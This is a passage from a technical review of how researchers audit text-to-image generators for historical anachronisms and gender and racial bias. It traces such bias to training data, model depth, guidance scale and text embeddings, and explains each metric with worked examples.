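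Offert (2023), in *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)*, had described the same default without measuring it. When asked for a colour photo of a fascist parade in 1935, DALL-E 2 produced an image with the palette of early Kodachrome slide film, and Offert found it very hard to get a picture of this subject without an old-film look. He concedes that this is not very surprising, because visual records of the past survive only in the media of its time.

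De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić object that depicting the 17th century in the style of a painting by default, though not a factual error, reinforces fixed ideas of how the past should look and leaves users with less control over style. Some quality tests may reward this stereotype. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), for example, includes the question of whether an image reflects the "iconic elements" of a period.

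### Smartphones in the 19th century

An anachronism is something that does not belong to the period shown. Because the likely anachronisms depend on the activity, HistVis uses the language model GPT-4o to propose, for each prompt, about nine things that might wrongly appear and to write a yes/no question about each. Three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL) then answer these questions for every image, and HistVis takes the majority answer.

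Take the prompt "A person communicating using a device in the 19th century". A telegraph would be a correct answer. A likely error is a modern communication device, so one question asks whether the person is using one. In one of the resulting images, all three models found a smartphone, and human annotators agreed. The image then counts towards two scores:

frequency = images containing the anachronism / all images

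severity = images containing the anachronism / images for which GPT-4o proposed it

Anachronistic communication devices appeared in 9 of 30 images of the 19th century from FLUX.1 (a severity of 0.30), 7 of 30 from SD3 (0.23) and none of 30 from SDXL. SD3 put modern equipment into all ten of its images of a person ironing in the 17th century. Modern clothing was the most frequent anachronism overall, but its severity for SD3 in the 19th century was only 0.09 because GPT-4o proposed it as a possible anachronism for nearly every prompt.

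SD3 produced the most anachronisms. About 15% of its images of the 17th and 18th centuries contained at least one, as did over 20% of those of the 19th century and 25% of those of the 1930s. FLUX.1 stayed at 12 to 13% in every century, and SDXL below 5%. SDXL's tendency to produce engravings may partly explain its low rate, since a model that imitates old prints has few examples of smartphones to copy. The judges may also recognise objects less easily in engravings.

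The smartphone probably appears because the generators associate communicating with phones so strongly that the period has too little influence, not because they associate the 19th century with phones. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić interpret such cases this way. The wording of their prompt may add to the effect, because people mostly use "device" for modern gadgets. A single picture can reflect associations with both the period and the activity. *On the Historical Gaze of Generative AI* (Stjernholm, Eriksson and Mohammadi Norén, 2025) examines how Stable Diffusion depicts Scandinavia in the 1930s. According to Malmö University's summary of the project, *AI produces stereotypical and anachronistic images when portraying the past*, the prompt "women talking on the phone" led to black-and-white photographs of women in period clothing with mobile phones.

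On a sample of SD3 images, the majority vote of the automatic judges agreed with human annotators 75% of the time, compared with 63 to 72% for each model alone. These rates can overstate how well the judges detect anachronisms. If the annotators saw anachronisms in about a fifth of the images, a method that never reported any would agree with them 80% of the time.

Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AnachroBench*, tested the same three models on 1,600 photographs from between 1870 and 1929, into which they had inserted modern objects such as golf carts and helicopters. The models usually detected the object but often still labelled the scene consistent with its time and place. Of the pictures in which each model detected the object, GPT-4o rejected 74%, Qwen2.5-VL 35% and Llama 3.2 23%.

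HistVis partly avoids this problem by using questions about particular objects. A judge can look for a smartphone without knowledge of when smartphones appeared, because GPT-4o has already labeled them as out of place. But checking for "modern clothing styles not typical for the 19th century" still requires historical knowledge, and clothing is one of the main things on which the three models disagreed. Supplying dates might help some judges. When Park and colleagues gave the models the date the inserted object came into use, GPT-4o's accuracy on 84 difficult pairs of original and altered photographs rose from 11% to 93%, while Llama 3.2's stayed at 5%.

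### Who appears in the past

For the third test, a face classifier called FairFace assigned a gender and one of seven racial categories to the faces in the images. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared the resulting shares with a plausible mix for each activity and period. For a group d, the two scores are

over-representation = max(0, share of d in the images − plausible share of d)

under-representation = max(0, plausible share of d − share of d in the images)

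If the plausible share of women is 30% and only 10% of the faces are women's, women are under-represented by 20 percentage points.

The generators differ widely. SDXL produced 930 men and 70 women for the 17th century, while SD3 produced 700 women and 300 men for the 1950s. FLUX.1 over-represented White people in all 20 activity categories, by between 19 percentage points (urban life) and 68 points (art). According to the paper's text, FLUX.1 also tends to over-represent men, but in the paper's table of averages men fall below their plausible share in 16 of the 20 categories, including by 44 points in art.

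The researchers got the plausible mix from GPT-4o rather than from historical data. They asked it to estimate percentages from "global historical context" and to avoid focusing on one region. This choice greatly affects the results for race, because most people in earlier centuries lived in Asia. An image of a White farmer is accurate for 18th-century France, but the score detects how often prompts with no location produce White people, as if most people in the past had lived in Europe and North America.

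De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked GPT-4o's estimates against published statistics on education, agriculture and work. The average error was 4.6 percentage points overall and 1.9 for gender, but for the 19th century it was 17 points for Europe's share and 12.5 for Asia's. They used continents because the statistics don't record race, and they didn't check the 17th and 18th centuries or the other 17 categories.

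Llama 3.2 gave similar estimates, but two language models can share the same mistakes. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?*, a 2026 conference paper, compared six language models with US census data on occupations from 1850 to 2024. All six did well for 1850–1880 and for the years since 1950 but did poorly for 1900–1940, which suggests gaps in the training texts. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić treat their estimates as a coarse reference for finding extreme cases. An error of 17 points could not account for an excess of 68, but it could account for many of the smaller deviations.

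### Accuracy and stereotype

Even a perfect reference could not show why a generator matches it. Suppose that 95% of a country's doctors were men in 1850 and 50% are today. A generator that draws 95% men for 1850 is accurate. If it also draws 95% men for today, the date has no effect, and the same stereotype happens to fit the earlier period. An auditor therefore has to check whether the output changes between periods when the reference does. In HistVis, FLUX.1's images of education skew female even for the 17th and 18th centuries, when GPT-4o's estimates give a male majority, so the activity seems to determine the gender regardless of the period.

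Cases where the historical record contradicts the stereotype are also informative. In the Scandinavian study, a prompt for pictures of the Danish writer Karen Blixen on safari produced a passive woman leaning against a car. Malmö University points out that real photographs show her shooting a lion.

The opposite error occurs when a system adds diversity that contradicts the historical record, as in the Gemini images of 2024. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this error with 756 entries about groups of people in historical events. GPT-4o determined who took part using retrieved Wikipedia passages rather than memory, and human checkers judged about 93% of a sample correct. One score is the share of racial categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If only White people took part in an event and the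 picture shows White, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven categories are right, so the score is 71%.

DALL-E 3 averaged 65% on this score. When the researchers added a request for people "from diverse racial groups", the score fell to 57%. They then kept that request but had a language model add relevant facts from Wikipedia passages about the participants, and the score rose to 69%. Much of the error thus came from missing information, which a system can look up.

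Checking a picture against historical sources can also mislead, because the surviving record is skewed. Archives and published sources document some people far better than others, and language models learn from what someone wrote down, preserved and digitised. If no Wikipedia passage mentions that a group took part in an event, the benchmark will probably count the group as absent and penalise a picture that includes it. But filling the gaps with an equal mix of people would also distort the past. A picture of an 18th-century parliament with equal numbers of men and women would hide the fact that women could not sit in it. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić do not settle how to balance these risks, and treat historical plausibility as one criterion alongside others, such as cultural sensitivity.

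Accuracy and diversity conflict most for prompts about particular events and institutions, where the record often shows who was there. They conflict much less for prompts like those in HistVis. An image of "a person plowing a field in the 18th century" could show someone from almost any group and be accurate for some part of the world. FLUX.1 produces more White people than a worldwide reference would include, so making its images more accurate by that standard would also make them more diverse.

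### Where the period could get lost

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić conclude from the anachronisms that the generators do not cleanly separate historical periods in their latent spaces. The images alone cannot establish this. A model might represent the 19th century distinctly and still draw a smartphone, because the word "device" affects what the person is holding more than the period does.

Some evidence suggests that the text encoder distinguishes periods. In *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) studied 37 models, including CLIP and its successors. They embedded sentences such as "Was introduced in the year 1850" for every year in a long range, and found that the embeddings follow a curved path, which they could turn into a timeline. The position of an image's embedding on this timeline gives an estimate of when the object in the image first appeared.

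CLIP itself may also associate period with style, even without a generator. Offert used it to search the photographs and artworks of the Museum of Modern Art in New York for "images of the Holocaust". All the results were black-and-white photographs, including one of volcanic lava from 1980 and one of shoes from 1995. This is only suggestive, because such a result is more likely in a collection with many black-and-white photographs.

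Neither experiment shows whether or how a generator uses the period information. An internal audit could test this by keeping the seed fixed and moving the prompt's embedding along the timeline. If the engraving style and the clothes changed with the date but the smartphone remained, the period information would be reaching the image, but the activity would have a stronger influence on whether a smartphone appears. If nothing changed, the generator would probably not be using that timeline.

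## Tracing bias to the training data

Counting generated pictures can show that a generator associates construction work with men, but not where it learned the association. To check whether it came from the training images, an auditor has to know who appears in those images and which words accompany them. Until 2025, researchers had such labels only for small parts of the large public datasets, so audits such as *Stable Bias* compared generators with labour statistics instead.

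### Labelling 200 million people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels the people in a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. LAION-400M stores links to the images, which disappear as websites change. The researchers used a September 2022 copy, which still had 90.7% of the original image-caption pairs. Girrbach and Alaniz also led the count of men and women across 3,217 prompts.

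First, a detection program drew a box around every person it found, 277 million in all. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. In a manual check of 200 images, 82.5% had correct boxes, 10% had a box around something that was not human, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.

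To label gender, three vision-language models sorted a sample of 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The researchers then used 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labeled identically, to train a smaller classifier that could process the whole dataset. The classifier gave the expected label for 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. This figure probably overstates its accuracy on ambiguous pictures, because the test boxes also came from cases where the models agreed. On two collections with human labels, the classifier was 95% and 90% accurate.

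For race and ethnicity, they searched the captions for words linked to each of seven groups, such as names of countries, and again kept the boxes on which the three models agreed. Human annotators often disagreed with each other, and the resulting classifier agreed with them about as often as they agreed among themselves. All the labels describe how people look to an observer, and the gender labels leave out non-binary people. Finally, another vision-language model wrote a short description of each person.

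By these labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times the share showing Black people, the next largest group. In more than half of the boxes, the person's race or ethnicity is unclear.

### Crime words and recurring themes

A group's overall share says little about the company it keeps in the captions. Girrbach and colleagues searched the original web captions for 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the dataset:

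Δ = (share among images with crime words / share in the dataset) − 1

If a group makes up 4% of the labelled images but 12% of those with crime words, Δ is 2, or +200%. In the actual data, Δ was +206% for people perceived as Middle Eastern, +51% for Black people, +57% for men, and −22% for both White and East Asian people.

These figures measure which words and people occur together, whether or not the caption accuses the person pictured. A caption with the word "terrorist" may accompany a picture of a police officer or a victim. The list also includes words that have harmless meanings, such as "battery". But such errors seem unlikely to explain why one group's share triples while another's falls.

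The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. But a separate hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions for images of women, and much of what it flagged was sexual content. Captions in a dataset can thus be more positive about women on average and still include more degrading ones.

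Adding pictures of an under-represented group would not necessarily remove such associations. Middle Eastern people are rare in LAION-400M, yet they are over-represented among the crime captions. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark, makes a related argument from the outputs of eight generators. The generators leaned towards stereotypes that depended on the context, whereas scarcity alone would have led them to under-represent minority groups in every context.

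The crime search could only find associations with words that the researchers had chosen. To look for others, they turned the 200 million descriptions of people into embeddings and trained sparse autoencoders to find recurring patterns in them. The researchers matched each feature to the closest of 2,392 topic names and recorded how often it was active for each of 14 groups, defined by gender and race or ethnicity. From this they estimated the link between a group i and a topic t:

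PMI(i, t) = log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) ]

This score, called pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of the lift used in Concept2Concept. It is 0 if the topic is as common in the group as elsewhere and positive if it is more common. The researchers averaged the scores over 24 autoencoders with different settings, since a single one might group the descriptions in an arbitrary way. Some of the strongest themes were:

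| Perceived group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, military | Islam, archaeology, data protection |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | markets, natural medicine |
| White | ice hockey, ageing, management | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

The general topics for White people, such as ageing and pregnancy, are consistent with White people being the default in the dataset. Some of the regional themes come partly from the method, because the race classifier learned from images whose captions named particular countries and cultures. Matching features to topics also produces errors. For Southeast Asian people, it returned the programming language Java, evidently because Java is also an island, and the researchers removed that topic. The vision-language model that wrote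 the descriptions may also have introduced its own associations, although the researchers found few crime-related words in the descriptions.

### How well the data predict the output

The labels can also be used to test whether associations in the data match those in a trained model. Girrbach and colleagues started with thousands of words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For each word c, they took the images whose captions contained it, left out those that showed both men and women, and calculated the female ratio, x_c, the same way as for the generated images.

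Next they measured the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 each made 100 or more images from the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word. The share of women among the images that showed exactly one recognisable person gives a second number, y_c. Each word is now a point on a graph, with its share of women in the data on one axis and its share in the output on the other. The regression finds the straight line that fits these points best:

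ŷ_c = a + b · x_c

Here ŷ_c is the output share that the line assigns to the word. The quality of the fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(y_c − ŷ_c)² / Σ(y_c − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average output share. The fraction compares the errors of the line with the errors of a guess that ignores the training data and assigns the average to every word. R² is 1 if all points lie on the line and 0 if the line is no better than that guess. It was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

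CLIP doesn't generate images, so y_c was instead the difference between how closely the word's embedding matched images of women and how closely it matched images of men. The researchers used CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself. R² was 0.71 when the test images showed people from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other collections. The headline figure that co-occurrences predict 60 to 70% of gender bias is based on these results.

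An R² of 0.64 still allows large errors. If the output shares vary between words with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the line's predictions are typically off by 30 × √0.36 = 18 points. An auditor who knows only that 40% of the training images for a job show women could not confidently predict whether women will appear in 20% or 55% of the generated images.

The word "predict" also has a narrow meaning here. The researchers scored the line on the same words they had used to fit it, so R² measures how closely the data and the output vary together, not how well the line would forecast new words. (A straight line fitted to so many words should do almost as well on new ones.) The R² also doesn't mean that the training data produced 64% of the male doctors in a set of images. Girrbach and colleagues wrote in a conference abstract that co-occurrences "linearly explained" the bias,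 but the full paper's "predicts" is more accurate because the regression does not establish a cause. To establish one, a researcher would have to change the shares in the training data, retrain the model and check whether the output changed with them.

Some evidence comes from models trained on different data. *Data Matters Most* compares OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a public version trained with the same objective but on LAION images. A larger encoder reduced gender skew in CLIP and increased it in OpenCLIP. If a change in size has opposite effects with different training data, the data probably matter a great deal. But OpenAI's data are secret, so the comparison cannot identify which property of the data is responsible.

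Several things could explain the remaining 30 to 40%. A more flexible curve raised R² by only one to three points, so the shape of the line accounts for little of it. Random variation in the generated images also contributes little, because with 100 images the standard error of a share is at most 5 points. Girrbach and colleagues consider indirect associations a more promising explanation. A word such as "welding" might seldom occur with people but often occur with "workshop", which occurs mostly with men, and the model could learn the link through "workshop".

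The regression data also differ somewhat from the data used to train the generator. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of the larger LAION-5B, and its text encoder from OpenAI's undisclosed collection. Finally, training or sampling may change the shares of women and men. Many words that appeared mostly with images of women in the training data still produced mostly images of men, and the output shares tended to be more extreme than those in the training data.

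The fit is also weaker within some groups of words. Almost all the crime words leaned male both in the data and in CLIP, but how strongly a word leaned in the data was only weakly related to how strongly it leaned in CLIP. The researchers reached no conclusion about race and ethnicity because too few words occurred often enough with people who were not White.

### The amplification paradox

A high R² does not rule out amplification. If a generator doubled every word's distance from an even split between women and men, turning 40% women into 30% and 60% into 70%, all the points would lie on a line and R² would be 1. To measure amplification, an auditor has to compare the size of the skews in the training data with those in the generated images.

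Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 62 occupations and early versions of Stable Diffusion. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, their measure is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive value means the output is further from equal shares than the data is. With 500 training images per occupation and 500 generated images for each of four prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average A of 12.57 percentage points. This is puzzling because training is supposed to make a model reproduce its data.

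The explanation is largely that people writing web captions are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of images of female mechanics had captions that stated the gender, compared with 30% of images of male mechanics. Auditors deliberately omit gender from their prompts, so the prompts resemble only the captions that also omit it.

The engineer case that Smith and colleagues cite comes from this paper, and it shows the effect clearly. Women make up 40% of the training images whose captions mention gender, 10% of those whose captions do not, and 25% overall. These figures fit together if each kind of caption accounts for half of the total, for example in a set of 1,000:

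| Captions for "engineer" | Images | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention gender | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Do not mention gender | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

For the prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer", 10% of the generator's images show women. If A is calculated against all captions, where the share is 25%, it is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. If it is calculated against only the relevant captions, those that don't mention gender, like the prompt, A is 40 − 40 = 0 because the share of women there is also 10%.

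Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. The training captions for "president" include the presidents of companies and cricket boards, while the prompt mostly produces heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation that were most similar to the prompt, using a separate text model. The closer the match, the less amplification remained:

| Comparison | Average A for Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
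|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the generator look less biased than it is, because many of the captions specify a gender. The generator followed such instructions 98% of the time, which leaves almost no room for bias. When the researchers used only captions without gender words as prompts, A was 2.05. A was significantly above zero in both cases.

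The remaining 4.35 points in the matched comparison depended on the prompt's wording. Amplification (A) was 1.11 for "a photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "a portrait photo of", a difference the researchers could not explain. They also excluded every occupation whose majority gender changed between the training data and the output, so a shift from mostly women in the training images to mostly men in the generated ones would not count as amplification. Girrbach and colleagues later found many words with this kind of reversal.

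The paradox also matters for the regression. Girrbach and colleagues calculated the training shares from all captions that contained a given word, including those that stated gender, such as "female mechanic", but their prompts did not mention gender. Part of what co-occurrences failed to predict may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from the model.

None of this makes the pictures more balanced. A user who types "engineer" still gets women in 10% of the pictures, because captions in the training data tend to leave out gender when the engineer is a man. A dataset with equal numbers of male and female engineers could produce the same result if its captions followed the same pattern. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions so that they resemble what users type.

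### Comparing the parts of one generator

In *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) looked for the same gender stereotypes about occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data, CLIP encoder and generated images before introducing Fair Diffusion.

They used CLIP to find images in LAION-5B that matched "a photo of the face of a firefighter" and similar sentences for about 150 occupations, instead of searching captions for the occupation's name. This gave them 1.83 million images. They then used the same sentences as prompts, generated 250 images for each, and labelled both sets with the same gender classifier. CLIP itself associated men with engineering and women with caregiving.

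The output was more skewed than the training data for 56% of the occupations, less skewed for 22%, and within four percentage points of it for the other 22%. With 250 images, the standard error can reach 3 points, so some occupations may be in the wrong category. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why amplification was more than twice as common as reduction.

Selecting images by their appearance avoids the difference between captions and prompts, but CLIP's associations can bias the selection. If CLIP scores images of men as better matches for "firefighter", the selected images will include a larger share of men than the dataset's firefighter images do. The training data would then look more skewed than they are, and the comparison would understate amplification. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the shift is difficult to attribute to any one component because the training images, the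 training objective and CLIP's associations interact.

### Amplification without captions

Experiments with small models can remove some of these complications. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained diffusion models that take no prompt at all, so captions could not affect the result. The training set was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 58.3% of the people are women. The models differed in how many encoding blocks they had, which are the stages that turn an image into a more and more abstract representation. Each model then generated 10,000 faces:

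| Encoding blocks | Women in the output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% |
| 3 | 60.8% |
| 4 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 69.6% |
| 6 | 71.2% |

Larger networks tend to have both more blocks and more parameters, so the researchers built a two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block model. Its output had 59.2% women, which suggests that the cause is depth rather than parameter count. Models trained on unequal numbers of handwritten sixes and nines behaved the same way.

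Hakemi and colleagues explain the effect by analogy with a vote among neighbours. If 60% of the training images belong to one group, and each new image takes the group of its single nearest neighbour, the majority group will get about 60% of the new images. If each new image instead takes the most common group among its nine nearest neighbours, and these are a random mix, the majority group will get about 73%. A more abstract representation merges more of the training images, which has a similar effect to using more neighbours. The deeper models also produced more varied pictures overall, so skew can grow even when variety increases. But the experiment used small models without text, and does not show how much depth contributes to the bias of a large generator.

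In a model with prompts, the guidance scale λ can also amplify a skew, because it exaggerates whatever the prompt adds. In an idealised case where the prompt changes only the shares of the groups, the guided share of a group g is proportional to

p(g | prompt)^λ × p(g | empty)^(1 − λ)

Suppose the model has learned that men make up 70% of the people shown for "doctor" and 50% of those shown for an empty prompt. With λ = 1, which means no exaggeration, 70% of the doctors it draws are men. The share rises to 84% with λ = 2 and to 93% with λ = 3. If the empty prompt already produced 80% men, the same formula with λ above 1 would lower the share of men among doctors, because men would be less common for "doctor" than for the empty prompt.

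Real sampling only roughly follows this formula, but a test in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) is consistent with its main implication. The test used a model that generates coloured digits, trained on data with a known share of red examples for each digit. Without guidance, the output stayed within about 2 percentage points of the training shares, and the gap widened as the guidance scale increased. But guidance cannot explain the CelebA result, because those models had no prompt whose effect it could exaggerate.

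Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found that other sampling settings also affect bias. Changing these settings could either amplify or reduce the bias, even when the trained model stayed the same. The amount of amplification therefore depends on the settings, so an audit that compares a generator with its training data has to report them along with the result.

### Concepts that generators lose or exaggerate

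The comparisons so far concern attributes the auditor chose, mostly gender. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared real and generated images across 32,000 concepts that no one had listed in advance. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B and gave the captions to four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Each real image therefore had a generated counterpart with the same caption, as in the strictest comparison by Seshadri and colleagues.

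An image-recognition model called DINOv2 turned all the pictures into embeddings, and a sparse autoencoder broke these down into concepts. For each concept k, the researchers compared its average activity in the two sets:

δ(k) = σ(average activity in generated images − average activity in real images)

The function σ maps the difference to the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means the concept is equally active in both sets. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

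All four generators suppressed more concepts than they exaggerated. The suppressed ones included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. On the project's website, Bohacek and colleagues describe a test in which the generators mostly failed to produce suppressed concepts.

The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82 between their values of δ. The correlations between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other two generators were only 0.41 and 0.46, although the researchers state that all four were trained on LAION-5B, so the training data alone cannot explain the differences. But the data seem to matter, because concepts that were rare in the real images tended to have larger errors. Some of that pattern may be noise, since 10,000 images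 contain few examples of a rare concept.

Bohacek and colleagues discuss object, texture and background concepts, but do not test the method on gender, race or age. Using it for social bias would require two changes. First, an auditor would have to calculate δ separately for each occupation. δ is an average over all captions, so if a generator drew too few women as doctors and too many as nurses, the errors could cancel. Second, the auditor would need captions that do not state or imply a person's gender. Many web captions do, which hides what the generator does when the prompt leaves gender open. The method will also miss any attribute that DINOv2 does not represent well.

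*RAIGen* is more relevant to social bias. It searches a generator's internal representations for attributes that the model has learned but rarely generates, including social and cultural ones. An auditor could use such a method to find what a model leaves out without starting from a list of groups, but would still need the training images to establish whether those attributes were equally rare in training.

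### When the training data are closed

Most companies that sell image generators do not publish their training data, so nearly all the evidence about large generators in this section comes from models trained on LAION images, mainly early versions of Stable Diffusion. An auditor of a closed system can compare its output with labour statistics, but cannot measure how much the system amplifies bias in its training data.

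Researchers do not always make their labels public. Girrbach and colleagues note that an earlier team never released the gender and profession labels it made for a billion images in WebLI, another large collection. They share their own gender and race labels only on request, because someone could misuse them for surveillance or profiling. Public datasets can also become unavailable, as LAION-5B did for a time after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it.

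Even for Stable Diffusion, the public images are only part of what the model learned from. Seshadri and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not released the training data for CLIP, the text encoder, so they could not separate the encoder's bias from the bias that comes from LAION. An auditor can still examine the encoder, because its weights are public.

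## How the words of a prompt carry bias into the picture

A word's embedding exists before the model generates an image, so an auditor can measure the embedding's associations without generating one. Showing that these associations affect the image is harder, and identifying which word they came from is harder still.

### Measuring associations between embeddings

The standard tool is the embedding association test, an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test from psychology. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) gives an example of the original test, in which a person who strongly associates flowers with pleasantness takes less time to match the two than to match insects with pleasantness. The embedding test replaces reaction times with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

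The auditor chooses two sets of attribute vectors, A and B, such as words for men and words for women, and two sets of target vectors, X and Y, such as two kinds of job. The association of a single target w is

s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = [average s over X − average s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all targets

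Four vectors are enough for an example. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, list these similarities from an older set of word embeddings:

| Target | cos with "man" | cos with "woman" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | +0.114 |
| Nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | −0.186 |

The difference between the two scores is 0.300 and their standard deviation is 0.150, so d = 2. This is the largest possible value, but it means little here, because with one target in each set d is always 2 or −2 unless the scores are equal.

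A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the result. The auditor redistributes the targets between X and Y in every possible way, and the p-value is the share of arrangements in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. With one target in each set there are only two arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.5. With four in each set there are 70, and it can be as low as 0.014. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) uses such a test to check whether pictures of fashion are closer than pictures of cars to pictures of women, relative to pictures of men.

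Steed and Caliskan (2021) extended the association test from words to images. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), they assembled about 200 images for 15 tests on gender, race, religion, age, disability and other attributes, and ran the tests on models trained on unlabeled images. They also examined a model that completes partial images, a forerunner of today's generators. Also in 2021, Goh and colleagues found single neurons in CLIP that linked regions or groups of people to charged ideas. *I-CARE* (2026) applied the association test to generated images, averaging each subject's embeddings over several seeds.

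The result depends on what the auditor feeds into the test. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that the choice of layer matters, and that the 15 tests leave out other biases, such as political ones. A significant result also describes only the embeddings, and a generator's images might not reflect the difference between two vectors, or might exaggerate it.

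### From a skewed embedding to a skewed picture

Kuchlous and colleagues proved that in one situation a generator cannot ignore the embedding. Let e be the text encoder, T the length of the denoising process, and L a limit on how quickly the network's prediction can change when the embedding changes. If

‖e(woman nurse) − e(nurse)‖ ≤ ε / (√T · L)

then the probability of any kind of image differs by at most ε between the two prompts. Suppose ε is 0.05 and "woman nurse" always produces a woman. "Nurse" then has to produce a woman at least 95% of the time.

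Kuchlous and colleagues concede that this degree of closeness is an extremely strong requirement. In real embeddings, a word is usually only slightly closer to one gender than to the other. In CLIP, "doctor" has a similarity of 0.962 with "male doctor" and 0.947 with "female doctor", and the proof does not establish how a difference of 0.015 affects the pictures. Nine of the 12 occupations they tested leaned male, including teacher and librarian, so part of the lean may come from the word "male" rather than from the jobs. Across 146 occupations, the lean in the embeddings correlated only mildly with the share of men in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

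Even a strong correlation would have been ambiguous, because Stable Diffusion's training images are skewed too. So the researchers trained a small diffusion model from scratch on balanced data, using the word embeddings from the example above. They made 36,000 synthetic training images of nurses, philosophers and people with no particular job, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. Each image illustrated several words, so an image of a female nurse was an example of "woman", "nurse" and "person".

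| Prompt | Usable images | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 109 | 59.6% |
| Person | 139 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 130 | 44.6% |

Half of the training images for each of these words showed women, so the difference most likely comes from the embeddings. The network learned to draw only women for "woman", and some of this probably carried over to "nurse" because its vector is close to the one for "woman".

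The numbers are small, however. The share for philosophers is well within what chance would produce from an even split, and the share for nurses is only two standard errors above 50%. The 15-point gap between them is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also discarded many unclear images, including 61 of the 170 they generated for "nurse", and one gender may have been easier to recognise than the other. If the result holds, a skewed embedding can bias the output of a model trained on balanced images, though the bias is much smaller than in commercial-scale generators.

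The same embeddings can also distort the evaluation of a generator. Developers often measure how well a picture matches its prompt with CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between the two in CLIP. Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses and scored each one against both words. For "doctor", photographs of men averaged 0.800 and those of women 0.780. For "nurse", men averaged 0.772 and women 0.833. By these averages, a generator that draws only women as nurses would score 3.8% higher on that prompt than one that draws equal numbers of men and women. A developer who picks the model with the best score could therefore pick the more stereotyped one. Kuchlous and colleagues suggest comparing each image with "male nurse" and "female nurse" and keeping the higher value, which made the score roughly independent of the gender ratio.

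### Measuring bias at successive stages

If a skew is already present in the text, an auditor may want to know how much the rest of the generator adds. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, generated 20 images for each of 28 jobs, sports, objects and scenes with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2. They then calculated the average association with men or women in four ways, using either text or images for the concept and either text or images for the genders. Two scores summarise the change from text to picture:

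diffusion bias: δ = | |image–image score| − |text–text score| |

amplification: α = | (sum of the two mixed scores) / (2 × text–text score) |

δ averaged 0.01 in both generators for concepts the researchers classed as male-dominated, and 0.05 for female-dominated ones such as nursing and gymnastics. α differed more between the two groups, averaging 1.47 for male-dominated concepts and 10.0 for female-dominated ones in DALL-E 2.

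The values of α are misleading because the text score in the denominator can be close to zero. Suppose the text score is 0.001 and the mixed scores average 0.026. Then α is 26, although the association grew by only 0.025. If the scores are 0.02 and 0.04, it grew by nearly as much, but α is 2. Gymnastics had an α of 26 in both generators even though its overall association was modest. (One published average is also wrong: α for male-dominated concepts in Stable Diffusion appears as 3.15, above the stated maximum of 2.87. The individual values average about 1.7.)

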